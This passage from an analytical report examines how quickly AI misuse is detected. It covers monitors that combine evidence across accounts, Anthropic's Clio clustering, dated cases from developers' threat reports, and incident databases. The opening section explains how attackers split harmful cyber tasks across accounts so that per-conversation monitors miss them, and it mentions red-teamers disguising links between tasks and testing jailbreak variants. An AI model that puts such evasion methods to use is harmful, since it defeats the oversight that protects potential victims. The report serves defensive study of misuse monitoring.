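An attacker can split a harmful task among several accounts so that each conversation looks harmless. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) simulated such cyberattacks. A standard monitor, which reads one conversation at a time, caught them about a fifth as often as it caught earlier kinds of attack.

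Their alternative combines weak evidence from different accounts. A standard monitor first scores how suspicious each request is. The system then converts the request into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and places it in a cluster with related requests from other users. When enough moderately suspicious requests have accumulated in a cluster, a language model reads them together and decides whether they belong to one attack. As with the CUSUM, evidence accumulates over time, but here it also accumulates across accounts. The system adds almost no delay to about 99% of requests.

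| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75% | 2.7% |
| 10 | Combined evidence | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Combined evidence | 66% | 1.5% |

Brown and colleagues also measured time to detection as the number of harmful steps completed before the first correct flag. In one comparison with 100 harmless conversations per harmful one, time to detection fell from 37.2 steps with the standard monitor to 25.4 with combined evidence. For a missed attack, they counted all of its harmful steps, as an AMOC curve does. Part of the improvement therefore comes from catching more attacks (85% against 68%) rather than catching the same attacks sooner.

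These delays are unusually relevant to emerging patterns because they are measured at a stated false positive rate, for misuse that no single conversation reveals. But the method blocked 4.3% of harmless conversations in the 25.4-step result. At that rate, a service with a million conversations a day would wrongly block about 43,000 of them. Harmful conversations may also be far rarer than one in a hundred on a real service, and the method's advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew very large.

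The monitor's instructions also already defined the forbidden cyber tasks, so the misuse was new only in how the attackers organised it. Six people spent two months trying to defeat the system, and the researchers used the results to improve it. They acknowledge that an attacker who works hard enough to disguise the connection between tasks can still hide evidence. But the exercise showed that the system catches ordinary jailbreaks, because people who develop them tend to try variants from several accounts.

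### Average lags that leave out the misses

Researchers have also simulated delays in tests for dangerous AI capabilities. These tests examine what a model can do, such as carry out a cyberattack, rather than how people misuse it. But their average lags have the same problem with missed cases as average detection delays for misuse.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, imagine a series of AI systems whose danger level rises by one unit at each step, on a scale that ends at 10. Evaluators want to know when the level passes 5. In one scenario, they test every level equally well. They miss the crossing just under 10% of the time and otherwise detect it after an average of 1.5 steps. In a second scenario, they test much less above level 6. They miss the crossing about 40% of the time, but when they do detect it, the average lag is shorter,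 at 1.27 steps.

The average falls because many of the late detections have become misses, which the average leaves out. If we count each miss as an infinite lag, the model's formulas give a median lag of about 1.4 steps with full testing and 2.9 with reduced testing. In another scenario, where the danger threshold is above the level at which testing drops off, the average lag is about one step even though the evaluators miss the crossing more than 80% of the time.

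*On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) applies a similar model to evaluators with limited budgets, who drop the hardest and most expensive tasks first. It defines the lag as the median delay among runs in which evaluators detect the crossing, and it also plots detection rates, which show how often they miss it. When scores were based on the share of tasks solved, tighter budgets lengthened the lag and made evaluators increasingly likely not to detect the crossing at any point between 2025 and 2030.

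### Finding patterns that have no name

Most detectors need some definition of harm. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how Anthropic searches its usage logs without one:

1. A language model summarises each conversation, for example as "write a letter that demands payment of a fine", and leaves out private details.
2. Software converts each summary into an embedding.
3. A clustering algorithm groups similar summaries.
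4. A language model reads examples from each cluster and writes a title and description.
5. The system arranges thousands of narrow clusters under a few dozen broad headings.
6. Analysts browse the result, which they can colour by features such as a cluster's size or growth rate.

The growth rate is especially useful for finding emerging misuse, because a small cluster that doubles every month stands out even if nobody has named it.

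In a validation test on 19,476 artificial conversations in several languages, Clio reconstructed the known topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. The test shows that Clio can sort conversations into broad topics, but it didn't measure how large a new pattern must be to get its own cluster. For example, a few dozen requests to forge summonses could easily end up in a large cluster called "draft legal letters".

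The misuse that Anthropic found with Clio is better evidence that the method works. One cluster contained requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but investigators found that a coordinated spam operation was behind the requests and removed the accounts. Another cluster revealed a network of accounts that used the same complicated prompt to generate sexual role-play. Anthropic also found accounts reselling access to Claude.

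Clio can also reveal gaps in existing classifiers. The researchers had a language model rate conversations for concern on a scale of 1 to 5, then compared each cluster's average rating with how often the classifiers flagged it. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. Where ratings were high but flags were rare, the classifiers were probably missing something. For instance, they often missed translations of sexually explicit text. This comparison works without a category for the missed harm, but only if the language model rates that harm as concerning.

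Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse. Sampling makes this worse. If fraudsters hold 50 of the 10 million conversations on a service in a day, a random sample of 100,000 has about a 61% chance of containing none of theirs, and it will rarely contain more than two. One or two conversations can't form a cluster. Anthropic estimated the cost of analysing 100,000 conversations at $48.81, so covering all 10 million would cost roughly $4,900 a day at the same rate, which a large company could afford. It would be cheaper to select relevant conversations first, as Anthropic did when it looked for misuse before the 2024 US elections.

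After clustering, someone also has to decide which clusters are harmful. *Hodoscope* (2026), a later system that looks for unexpected misbehaviour by AI agents, produces a ranked list of actions for people to review. Its designers measure how many actions a reviewer must examine before finding the first confirmed problem. Dividing that number by the actions reviewed per day gives the delay that review adds, so a problem 120th on the list adds three days if a reviewer checks 40 actions a day. The measure does not include how long the behaviour had been going on before it reached the list.

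### How a privacy minimum delays detection

When Clio produces results for general analysis, it discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations, because a very small cluster might identify someone. People who see only those results therefore can't find a pattern until it has spread to enough accounts.

*CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how to extract private information from Clio's output, gives fewer than 50 chats as an example of a cluster too small to keep. Suppose the minimum is 50 accounts, and a new scam starts with one account and doubles its number of accounts every month. It would reach the minimum after log₂(50), or about 5.6, months. Better clustering could not make the detection delay shorter than that.

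Sampling raises this floor. If the analysis covers a random tenth of accounts, the scam needs about 500 accounts before 50 of them appear in the sample:

| Minimum accounts per cluster | Shortest delay, all accounts | Shortest delay, 10% of accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 months | 5.6 months |
| 20 | 4.3 months | 7.6 months |
| 50 | 5.6 months | 9.0 months |

Halving the minimum allows an alarm only one month earlier, but most of the misuse before the original alarm happens in that month. The scam's users accumulate about 71 account-months of use by the time it reaches 50 accounts, compared with about six by the time it reaches five. Lowering the minimum from 50 to five therefore allows an alarm just over three months earlier and avoids more than 90% of the misuse that would otherwise come before it.

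The actual delay is likely to be longer. If the algorithm divides the scam equally between two clusters, neither will reach the minimum for another month, and then an analyst still has to notice it. A gang that never uses more than 30 accounts would not appear.

Tamkin and colleagues explain that Anthropic's safety investigations do not apply these minimum sizes, and that a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. The minimums therefore apply to results that Anthropic prepares for wider use, and to outside researchers who have only those results, but they don't limit how quickly Anthropic's own investigators could find a scam.

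Stronger privacy protection can make small patterns even harder to see. *Urania* (2025) builds a similar hierarchy, with about 4,000 narrow summaries under roughly 70 headings, but uses *differential privacy*. Differential privacy mathematically guarantees that adding or removing one person's data, or one record, barely changes the output. A system with that guarantee can't reliably reveal a pattern of only a few records, so it is a poor choice for finding a scam in its first weeks.

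### What developers have published about delay

Clio and the Iris Cyber Probe are both developers' own systems, but neither company's published tests report how long it takes to detect a new misuse pattern at a fixed false alarm rate. Reflection AI fixed the false alarm rate but measured timing only within a session. Tamkin and colleagues describe real misuse across many accounts, but they don't say when the operations began, when the clusters first looked suspicious, or how many harmless clusters analysts investigated.

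The closest measurement comes from Brown and colleagues, university researchers who used simulated traffic. They measure delays in steps rather than days, and give their false positive rate as a share of conversations rather than as false alarms per month. Another developer may have published the missing figure, and Anthropic could probably calculate a version of it from its own investigation records.

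## What developers' misuse reports reveal about timing

Anthropic and OpenAI publish threat reports on some of the misuse that their investigators have found and stopped. These reports are the closest public substitute for the investigation records. They mostly describe how an operation worked and who was behind it, but they include enough dates to show whether some bans came in time.

The longest report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, so any undated ban must fall within those nine months.

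### Ten cases with dates

The first three cases below come from Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) and the fourth from its *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The next five come from the September 2026 report, and the last from OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. "ND" means the developer did not disclose the date.

| Case | Earliest dated misuse | Alarm | Ban | Published | Harm before the ban |
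|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korean malware group | 22 Oct 2024 | 22 Oct 2024 | 22 Oct 2024 | Aug 2025 | None using Claude |
| Ransomware seller | 17 Jan 2025 | ND | ND | Aug 2025 | Ransomware on sale from $400 |
| Data extortionist | ND | June 2025 | ND | Aug 2025 | Possibly 17 or more organisations in a month |
| Chinese espionage group | ND | Mid-Sept 2025 | Over the next ten days | Nov 2025 | About 30 targets, a handful breached |
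| Fake news network | Mid-2025 | 11 Sept 2025? | Dec 2025 or later | Sept 2026 | 8,913 articles, few real readers |
| Former Sputnik Moldova editor | Before 28 Sept 2025 | ND | Dec 2025 or later | Sept 2026 | False claims about the president before an election |
| Fake dating apps | April 2026 | ND | By Aug 2026 | Sept 2026 | Bots talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks |
| Virus research platform | May 2026 | May 2026 | May 2026 | Sept 2026 | Claude blocked the riskiest requests |
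| Drone swarm developers | Mid-May 2026 | ND | By Aug 2026 | Sept 2026 | Code loaded onto real circuit boards |
| Russian front organisation | May 2026 | By 8 Oct 2026 | By 8 Oct 2026 | 8 Oct 2026 | Fake leaked documents |

Misuse often begins before the earliest date a report gives for it. The ransomware seller, for example, first advertised on 17 January 2025 and must have started building the product before that.

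The North Korean case is the only one with every stage dated to the day. The group created four accounts, and Anthropic's automated systems banned two of them before anyone typed a prompt. The group then abandoned the other two. The zero delay is impressive, but the systems detected a known group, not a new pattern of misuse. The group used internet addresses and domains that Google and the security company Silent Push had already published.

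Anthropic disclosed when it detected the espionage campaign but not when the campaign began. MITRE, a non-profit organisation that catalogues cyberattacks, dates the campaign to September 2025, which would make the detection delay about two weeks at most. However, MITRE may have taken the month from Anthropic's account, in which case the date adds no information about when the campaign began.

Two other cases give rough limits on how long Anthropic took to ban the users. The drone developers, a small Russian team, began their project in mid-May 2026, so Anthropic banned them within about three and a half months. The fake news network belonged to a French advertising agency that ran about 70 invented news sites. Anthropic's wording leaves it unclear whether its alarm came on 11 September 2025 or whether the sites published nearly identical articles that day and investigators noticed them later.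 If the alarm came that day, at least 81 days passed before the ban.

Anthropic nevertheless says that it disrupted this network early, before it could build a real audience. The ban was early measured by audience size, but the network had already existed for months and published thousands of articles.

A discovery date missing from one report sometimes appears in a later one. Anthropic's August 2025 report gave none for the data extortionist, but its espionage report three months later mentioned that the company had identified the case in June.

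### Who noticed first

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic explains how it found each of nine influence operations. It found seven through its own detection systems or investigations. It found the other two after receiving tips, one from a group that investigates the Russian mercenary company Wagner and one from OpenAI, which had seen banned users return to its platform.

Detection in the August 2025 cases depended more on luck or on outsiders. Investigators found the data extortionist through what Anthropic calls "ad hoc threat hunting", a search that somebody chose to run. The same kind of search uncovered a nine-month Chinese campaign against Vietnamese telephone companies and government databases. Anthropic's clustering tool, Clio, led investigators to a Russian-speaking malware developer. News reports led them to many accounts used by North Koreans who had obtained remote jobs under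 false identities, so the lead time over the first public report was negative in that case.

In principle, an AI developer can notice an influence operation before a social network does. Anthropic points out that a social network usually sees the finished posts, whereas operators may use Claude while they are still planning. In June 2026, the company banned an account that was building a system to profile social media users in Iran and the Gulf. The system was still in its pilot stage, and Anthropic found no evidence that anyone had used its later stages against real targets.

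The fake dating apps were harder to recognise because the fraud was not visible in any single conversation. The instructions looked like those for an ordinary companion chatbot, and the payments happened elsewhere. The idea was also not new. Anthropic had described a romance scam bot in August 2025, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) described a fake dating agency that used an automated chatbot. The onset was in 2025 if we count the apps as a larger version of an old pattern, or in April 2026 if we count them as a new one.

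Misusers sometimes reveal when their own activities took place. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the Russian operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior. In one report, they claimed to have used a fake government email address in May 2026. Such reports can date events off the platform, though people may exaggerate their success to a superior. They are less useful for early detection because people usually report on an operation after carrying it out.

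### Attacks that take hours

Several attackers in the September 2026 report moved much faster than an investigator could. An affiliate of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and threatens to publish it, went from a single stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Another affiliate copied over 2,100 sets of login tokens belonging to more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. A separate Russian-speaking group attacked about thirty AI companies in about four days.

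Some of the misuse behind such attacks lasted much longer. ShinyHunters affiliates spent about three weeks using one stolen API key, which works like a password and lets software use a model with the charges billed to the key's owner. In spring 2026, a French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys and got into at least 14 of 42 targets. The activist's software switched between keys and mixed its requests with the owners' normal traffic, so an unusual request could pass for a legitimate customer's.

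Three weeks is 168 times as long as three hours, but the comparison makes detection look slower than it was. The three weeks covered several attacks, and Anthropic does not say when its own monitoring raised an alarm or who shut off the key. If the key's owner cancelled it, the three weeks do not measure Anthropic's monitoring. The fastest attacks are also the most likely to appear in a threat report.

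A daily review of suspicious accounts would come too late for the victim of a three-hour attack. Protecting that victim requires a classifier that blocks requests as they arrive. Slower monitoring can still protect later victims. If Anthropic had stopped the campaign against AI companies after one day, the group would have reached seven or eight companies instead of thirty, assuming it worked at a steady pace.

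The espionage campaign had the same mismatch. In one example from Anthropic, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes checking its results. Anthropic then took ten days to map the operation, banning accounts as it found them. Part of that time may have been unavoidable, because banning the first account immediately protects some victims but also warns the attackers before investigators have found the other accounts.

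Malware can spread even faster than this. Samples from the Russian-speaking developer appeared on VirusTotal, a website that checks suspicious files, within two hours of Claude writing the code. Anthropic took the uploads as a sign that people might already be using the malware, but the developer could have uploaded some samples to test whether antivirus programs recognised them. If the malware had reached victims by then, a monitor would have needed to raise an alarm and stop the developer within two hours to protect them.

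Attackers can also react quickly to detection. A Russian espionage group built a system in which AI agents checked whether security products recognised its malware and, if so, rewrote it until it was no longer recognised. If attackers can repair their tools automatically, earlier detection gives defenders less time than it used to.

### What happens after a ban

The first protective action may not stop the misuse. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The request led investigators to a platform that gave dozens of researchers covert access to Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts that month, but the operator returned within days. The platform later began sending sensitive biology requests to other companies' models, and the chikungunya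 research continued.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) also describes a Russian influence operation that returned after a ban. Its operators used ChatGPT to write prompts, apparently for other companies' video models. A developer that repeatedly bans such an operation could record a short delay between alarm and ban each time, even if the operation continues for years.

A ban may also come after the misuser no longer needs the model. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. The finished system ran on the service's own computers with a different model. Anthropic's ban on the consultant stopped further development but did not affect the surveillance. The useful reference event here would be the day the system began operating, which Anthropic does not disclose.

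### Lead time over elections and model releases

A few cases have a natural reference event, even though their exact dates are missing:

| Case | Reference event | What the dates show |
|---|---|---|
| Former Sputnik Moldova editor | Moldovan election, 28 September 2025 | Ban at least 64 days late |
| Kenyan political posts | General election, 2027 | Ban at least four months early |
| Yemeni rocket developers | Test firing of a guided rocket | Ban came after the test |
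| Zhipu's copying of cyber skills | Release of its GLM 5.3 model | Alarm apparently came first; number of days undisclosed |
| MiniMax's copying of Claude | Release of the model in training | Alarm came first; number of days undisclosed |

The two election figures use the earliest possible date for the Moldovan ban and the latest possible date for the Kenyan ban. The Moldovan ban came no earlier than 1 December 2025, 64 days after the vote, so the usable lead time was −64 days or worse. The Kenyan ban came by the end of August 2026, at least four months before an election in 2027. But the Kenyan operator had already used Claude to praise a minister in posts about electricity prices, so the ban was early only relative to the election.

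A Yemeni team used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The team's test appears to have failed, and within hours they returned to Claude to find out why. Anthropic eventually banned the accounts, but the team had already built simulation tools that worked without Claude.

The last two rows involve *distillation*, which means training a cheaper model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers often do this with their own models, but Anthropic objects when competitors use fake accounts to do it with Claude. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, February 2026) reports that Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign while it was still running and before MiniMax released the model it was training. Anthropic does not give the date of the alarm or of the release, so outsiders can tell only that the lead time was positive. Anthropic could probably calculate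 the number of days, because it confirmed the timing against MiniMax's public product plans.

The usable lead time is less certain. Anthropic says it could follow the campaign from data collection to the launch of MiniMax's model, which suggests it may not have stopped the copying immediately. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges in all. An alarm a month before MiniMax's launch would be of little use if MiniMax already had most of the data it needed.

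For distillation, the amount copied before the ban is therefore a better measure than the number of days before release. Alibaba's later campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. At that rate, six days would exceed the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together in February. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 of the accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to others. By the time of the September report, it had used the answers to train three versions of its Qwen model.

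The first public report is often a poor reference event for these cases because the developer writes it. Only a report by somebody else can show whether the developer was ahead. Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, notes that nobody had previously attributed the Russian campaigns to Russia. If OpenAI measured its lead over the first report to do so, the lead would be the time between its own detection and publication. Waiting another six months to publish would add six months to that lead, even though OpenAI had detected the campaigns no earlier.

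Microsoft provided such a report in July 2026, describing how the Russian espionage group attacked people through hotel WiFi. Anthropic publicly described the same attacks in September. Anthropic does not say when it first detected them, so Microsoft may not have found them first.

### A rise in risk among 832 banned accounts

Studying many accounts together can reveal a change that no single case would show. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They left out other banned accounts that lacked enough detail to analyse.

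They summarised each account's activity and matched it to ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attackers' techniques. This produced 13,873 observations of 482 techniques. They then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of three components: how threatening the user seemed, how much the model contributed, and how much damage resulted or could have resulted.

The researchers added the components instead of multiplying them so that a zero on one would not make the whole score zero. Somebody who builds working malware but has no known victim can therefore still get a high score. This suits early detection better than a score that requires proof of damage, but a high score does not predict a successful attack.

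The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. If both halves had about the same number of accounts, chance would typically produce a difference of about three percentage points, so the 22.6-point rise in this sample is almost certainly not due to chance.

It is less clear that misuse in general became riskier. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. The selection of accounts could also have raised the risky share. If the number of risky accounts stayed the same but the researchers had enough detail on only half as many low-risk accounts in the second period, the risky share would rise from 33.5% to about 50%. More capable models could raise the scores too, since one component measures how much the model helped.

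The researchers do have other evidence that behaviour changed. In the second half of the year, users asked for less help with writing malware and phishing messages, and more help with work inside networks they had already entered. Searches for user accounts on victims' systems became 8.9% more common. But the median user used 16 techniques in both halves, so a monitor that counted techniques would have missed the shift. A monitor that tracked the risk score could have detected it.

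### When the shift could first have been seen

The study came out on 3 June 2026, but Anthropic could have noticed the rise much earlier if it had scored each account when banning it. The formula for the shortest possible detection delay, ln(G)/I, gives a rough estimate of how much earlier.

Suppose the risky share jumped from 33.5% to 56.1% in mid-September 2025, halfway through the study. Each banned account would add about 0.107 units of evidence on average. An alarm set to allow one false alarm a year goes off at about 5.9 units, which would take about 55 accounts. The sample contains about 2.3 accounts a day, so detection would take about 24 days. Anthropic could have known about the jump by the second week of October, nearly eight months before it published the result.

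A gradual rise is more likely than a jump. If the share rose in a straight line, the two averages imply that it went from about 22% at the start of the year to 67% at the end:

| Three-month period | Average risky share |
|---|---|
| March to June 2025 | 28% |
| June to September 2025 | 39% |
| September to December 2025 | 50% |
| December 2025 to March 2026 | 62% |

With about 208 accounts in each period, the difference between the first two periods would have been about two and a half times the typical chance variation. That would have justified a closer look in September 2025, and by December there would have been little doubt that the change was real.

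These estimates are optimistic. Guru and colleagues developed the scoring method for this analysis, so the scores may not have existed in 2025. For a fair back-test, Anthropic would also have needed to choose this measure in advance. The calculation starts from the date of each ban, although the misuse began earlier.

Before publishing the study, Anthropic had already given Verizon, the American telecommunications company, an analysis of 11 months of the data for Verizon's annual report on data breaches. Those months would have ended around February 2026, so part of the delay before June was the time needed to finish and publish the study rather than to notice the trend.

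### Why these cases can't give an average delay

Averaging the intervals in the first table would be misleading because most rows lack either an onset or an alarm. Anthropic also says that the cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones.

That choice could bias an average of the published delays in either direction. The delays may be longer than usual because a nine-month espionage campaign makes a better story than a fraudster caught by a classifier on the first day. But a company also has an obvious reason to include cases that it stopped before they did much damage, which could make the delays shorter.

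Developers' reports leave out misuse that nobody has found, and right truncation makes detection delays look shorter than they are. Anthropic gives one hint of what a deliberate search can add. Its investigators examined 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions and found about 35 separate biological research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could also have helped to make weapons. Anthropic does not say how many of these efforts its monitors had already flagged, which would have given a rough idea of how much the monitors miss.

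The victims can be just as hard to count. Anthropic's figure of 25,000 people on the dating apps covers only two weeks in April 2026. If the apps had already been running for months, the total could be much higher, but multiplying the figure by the number of two-week periods would count regular users more than once.

### Reasons to withhold dates

Anthropic gives a good reason for withholding names in its biological cases. The people involved are working scientists, the company does not claim that they meant harm, and naming them or their laboratories could endanger them. Guru and colleagues also removed identifying details from their data. Neither report explains why it leaves out dates.

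Developers have some plausible reasons for leaving dates and times out of their misuse reports. Attackers could use the exact time of an alarm to work out which request gave them away. Publishing a date could also help a journalist identify a victim that reported a break-in the same week, or interfere with a police investigation. In many cases, investigators probably don't know when the misuse began.

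These arguments are stronger for some dates than for others. A banned user already knows the date of the ban, so publishing it reveals little. The alarm date is more sensitive, but rounding it to the nearest month would hide which request triggered the alarm. If investigators are unsure when the misuse began, they can give a range. A police investigation may justify delaying publication, but not necessarily withholding the dates permanently.

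Embarrassment may be a bigger obstacle to publishing dates. A developer that admits to a nine-month delay looks worse than a competitor that publishes no dates, even if the competitor is slower. Vague wording avoids the comparison. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), for example, says the company "recently banned" the accounts, which could mean last week or two months ago.

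A developer could publish the length of each interval instead of the dates. An interval such as "about 80 days from alarm to ban" would help an attacker much less than the server addresses, domains and account names that Anthropic already publishes.

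## Incident databases, social media and mandatory reports

Developers' reports leave out most of the dates needed to calculate a delay, but some evidence of AI-related harm comes from victims' complaints online, journalists' investigations, and the few laws that require companies to notify the authorities. These outside signals could reveal misuse that a developer has missed. They could also provide reference events for judging the developer's own alarms, as long as we know how long after the misuse they appear.

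The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reports, mostly news articles, which its editors group into incidents. In October 2025 it contained about 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses language models to find incidents in the news. It lists more than 17,000 incidents, according to *Move Fast and Mend Things*.

### Why raw counts mislead

The number of recorded incidents can rise because AI systems have become more harmful, because more people use them, or because journalists pay more attention. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), for example, examines how often chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, when American users sought support. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024, with one case each. For 2025 it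 had 12 entries, with an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 cases.

Six of the 12 entries describe individual people and three describe safety tests. Most of the several-thousandfold increase in the count probably comes from the other three, one of which is based on OpenAI's statement of how many of its users were affected. If so, the count rose largely because OpenAI published that figure.

Growth in use is easier to correct for, in principle. *Exposure* is the amount of use in which harm could occur, such as conversations or miles driven. Suppose reports of forged summonses rise from 20 to 60 a year while conversations with chatbots rise from 100 million to 400 million. The rate falls from 0.20 to 0.15 reports per million conversations. Mengesha and colleagues would classify this trend as "mitigating", because harm per use is falling while use grows. This classification is useful for judging whether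 safeguards work, but a developer looking for an emerging misuse pattern also needs to know about the extra 40 reports. Their case study also compares whole calendar years, so it can't show a trend until the second year is over.

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, used methods from disease surveillance to correct for late reporting, exposure and media attention. They studied self-driving cars and deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) in the AI Incident Database:

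| Correction | Self-driving cars | Deepfakes |
|---|---|---|
| Late reports | Scale up the last six months of counts | Scale up the last four months, by up to five times |
| Exposure | Miles driven autonomously in California | Popularity of eight deepfake and voice-cloning tools on GitHub |
| Media attention | None | Google searches for "deepfake" |

Correcting for late reports is a form of nowcasting and depends on how long reports usually take. For self-driving cars, the mean delay from incident to report was 170 days. The curve the researchers fitted to these delays has a median of about 17 days, so a minority of very late reports accounts for most of the mean. Some of these may be follow-up articles, because the data contain 565 reports about 75 incidents. A news story about a trial two years after a crash would raise the mean, even if the crash had been public knowledge within hours.

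Deepfake incidents since 2021 had a median delay of one day and a mean of 17 days. Before 2019, delays of several years were common because people discovered old incidents in retrospect. Journalists have probably become faster, but right truncation also contributes to the difference. The delay only covers the time from an incident's recorded date to its appearance in the news, so it is little help in measuring how long a scam ran before anyone noticed.

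Exposure is much harder to measure for deepfakes than for cars. To estimate it, Abraham and colleagues added up the eight tools' stars on GitHub, a code-sharing website where programmers can "star" projects they like, with each star losing half its weight every two years. Stars measure programmers' interest in a tool, not how many deepfakes people make with it, and they leave out commercial apps. This choice of measure strongly affects the estimated risk. From February to September 2025, the database gained 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the highest level in the data, yet the adjusted risk was close to its historical average because the star count had grown so much.

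The correction for media attention could also remove some of the signal. A one-standard-deviation increase in searches for "deepfake" was associated with 88% more incidents in the model, though this could be due to chance (p = 0.12). Some of those searches may come from people who have just heard about a new wave of deepfake fraud, in which case correcting for them would make the wave look smaller.

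### Self-driving cars and the mandatory record

Self-driving cars are a rare case in which the AI Incident Database can be checked against a more complete record. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues compared the two records from 2019 to early 2025. The database had between zero and four incidents a month, while the DMV had up to 22 collisions. The monthly counts had a correlation of only 0.12. Shifting the database's counts by two months to allow for late reporting raised the correlation only to 0.20, which was still not statistically significant.

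The researchers also used a set of rules to assign each month to one of six phases, such as "rare occurrence" or "rapid expansion", separately for each record. The phases matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was therefore (15.3 − 9.7)/(100 − 9.7), or 0.062.

Part of this disagreement was unavoidable because the database had no incidents in 54% of months, which put them in a phase that the DMV record never entered. In the other 39 months, the phases matched 13 times, compared with about eight expected by chance. That is better than a kappa of 0.062 suggests, but still far too weak to rely on. The records also cover different events, since the DMV counts minor collisions in California while the database collects newsworthy incidents from anywhere.

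News coverage can make incidents appear to increase when they are falling. In October 2023, a car run by the robotaxi company Cruise dragged a pedestrian, and the company suspended its operations. Cruise's reported collisions, which had been running at six to eight a month, fell to almost none. Over the same period, incidents in the AI Incident Database rose slightly, probably because of the publicity.

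The mileage data cover only December 2020 to November 2024. In that time, the companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in California and the database recorded 39 incidents, or 1.67 per million miles. The number of incidents stayed roughly flat while the rate appeared to fall. Abraham and colleagues take this to mean that growth in driving, rather than worsening safety, explains the number of incidents. They may be right, but the fall in the rate was not statistically significant (p = 0.27), and some of the incidents happened outside California.

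### A break found with later data

Deepfakes have no mandatory record to compare with. The researchers searched the adjusted data for *changepoints*, dates that best divide a series into periods with different averages. They found that risk rose in March 2022 and stayed at the higher level for 43 months, until the data ended. Raw counts did not surge until 2023, so the method might appear to have detected the problem about a year early.

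The algorithm chose March 2022 using three and a half years of later data. The corrections also used later information, because the researchers fitted their model to the whole period and chose the eight tools from a list of the most popular ones in December 2025.

We can estimate roughly when a real alarm would have gone off. From October 2021 to December 2022, the database gained about 0.7 deepfake incidents a month, up from about 0.3. A typical month at the new rate adds 0.19 units of evidence, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If we accept one false alarm every five years, the alarm threshold is ln(60), or about 4.1 units, which would take 21 months to reach. A CUSUM that started to rise in March 2022 would have reached only about two units by the end of the year. It would most likely have passed the threshold in early 2023, when incidents began to average 6.7 a month. By then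 the raw counts were surging too, so the lead time would have been close to zero.

The date of the break also depends on how the researchers set up the analysis:

| Analysis | Start of the higher level |
|---|---|
| Main analysis, three periods | March 2022 |
| Stars lose half their weight in 6 or 12 months | February 2022 |
| Separate check with a 24-month half-life | September 2021 |
| Five periods instead of three | January 2023 |

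All four versions find a lasting increase, so the increase itself is fairly convincing. But the dates they give for it span 16 months, and the latest coincides with the surge in raw counts. Abraham and colleagues link the March 2022 break to the release of easy face-swapping tools such as Roop, but this explanation is also doubtful because they write in their appendix that Roop triggered the viral surge of 2023.

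### The case for expert panels

Abraham and colleagues conclude that statistics alone are not enough to identify which phase a harm is in. They propose that panels of experts decide, using the statistics as one source of information, much as health officials declare an epidemic. The Cruise suspension is a good argument for this, because anyone who followed the industry knew that the cars had been taken out of service.

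To show that it can work, the researchers read the database's reports on self-driving cars themselves. They set aside Tesla's cars, which have a human supervisor, and assumed that companies rarely make their cars less safe and that the amount of driving therefore largely determines the risk. They picked out three turning points: Waymo's first incident in February 2016, a Cruise collision in June 2022, and the Cruise accident of October 2023. In the conference abstract, Abraham and colleagues say this kind of reading "recovers regime boundaries the statistics miss".

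The evidence for that claim is weak. The changepoint algorithm found five breaks in the DMV record: April 2020, February 2021, December 2021, August 2023 and November 2024. The same algorithm found two of these, February 2021 and November 2024, in the AI Incident Database. The experts' last two turning points came about six months and two months after the nearest DMV breaks, December 2021 and August 2023. The experts therefore found different breaks from the algorithm, but not more of them, and they found them late.

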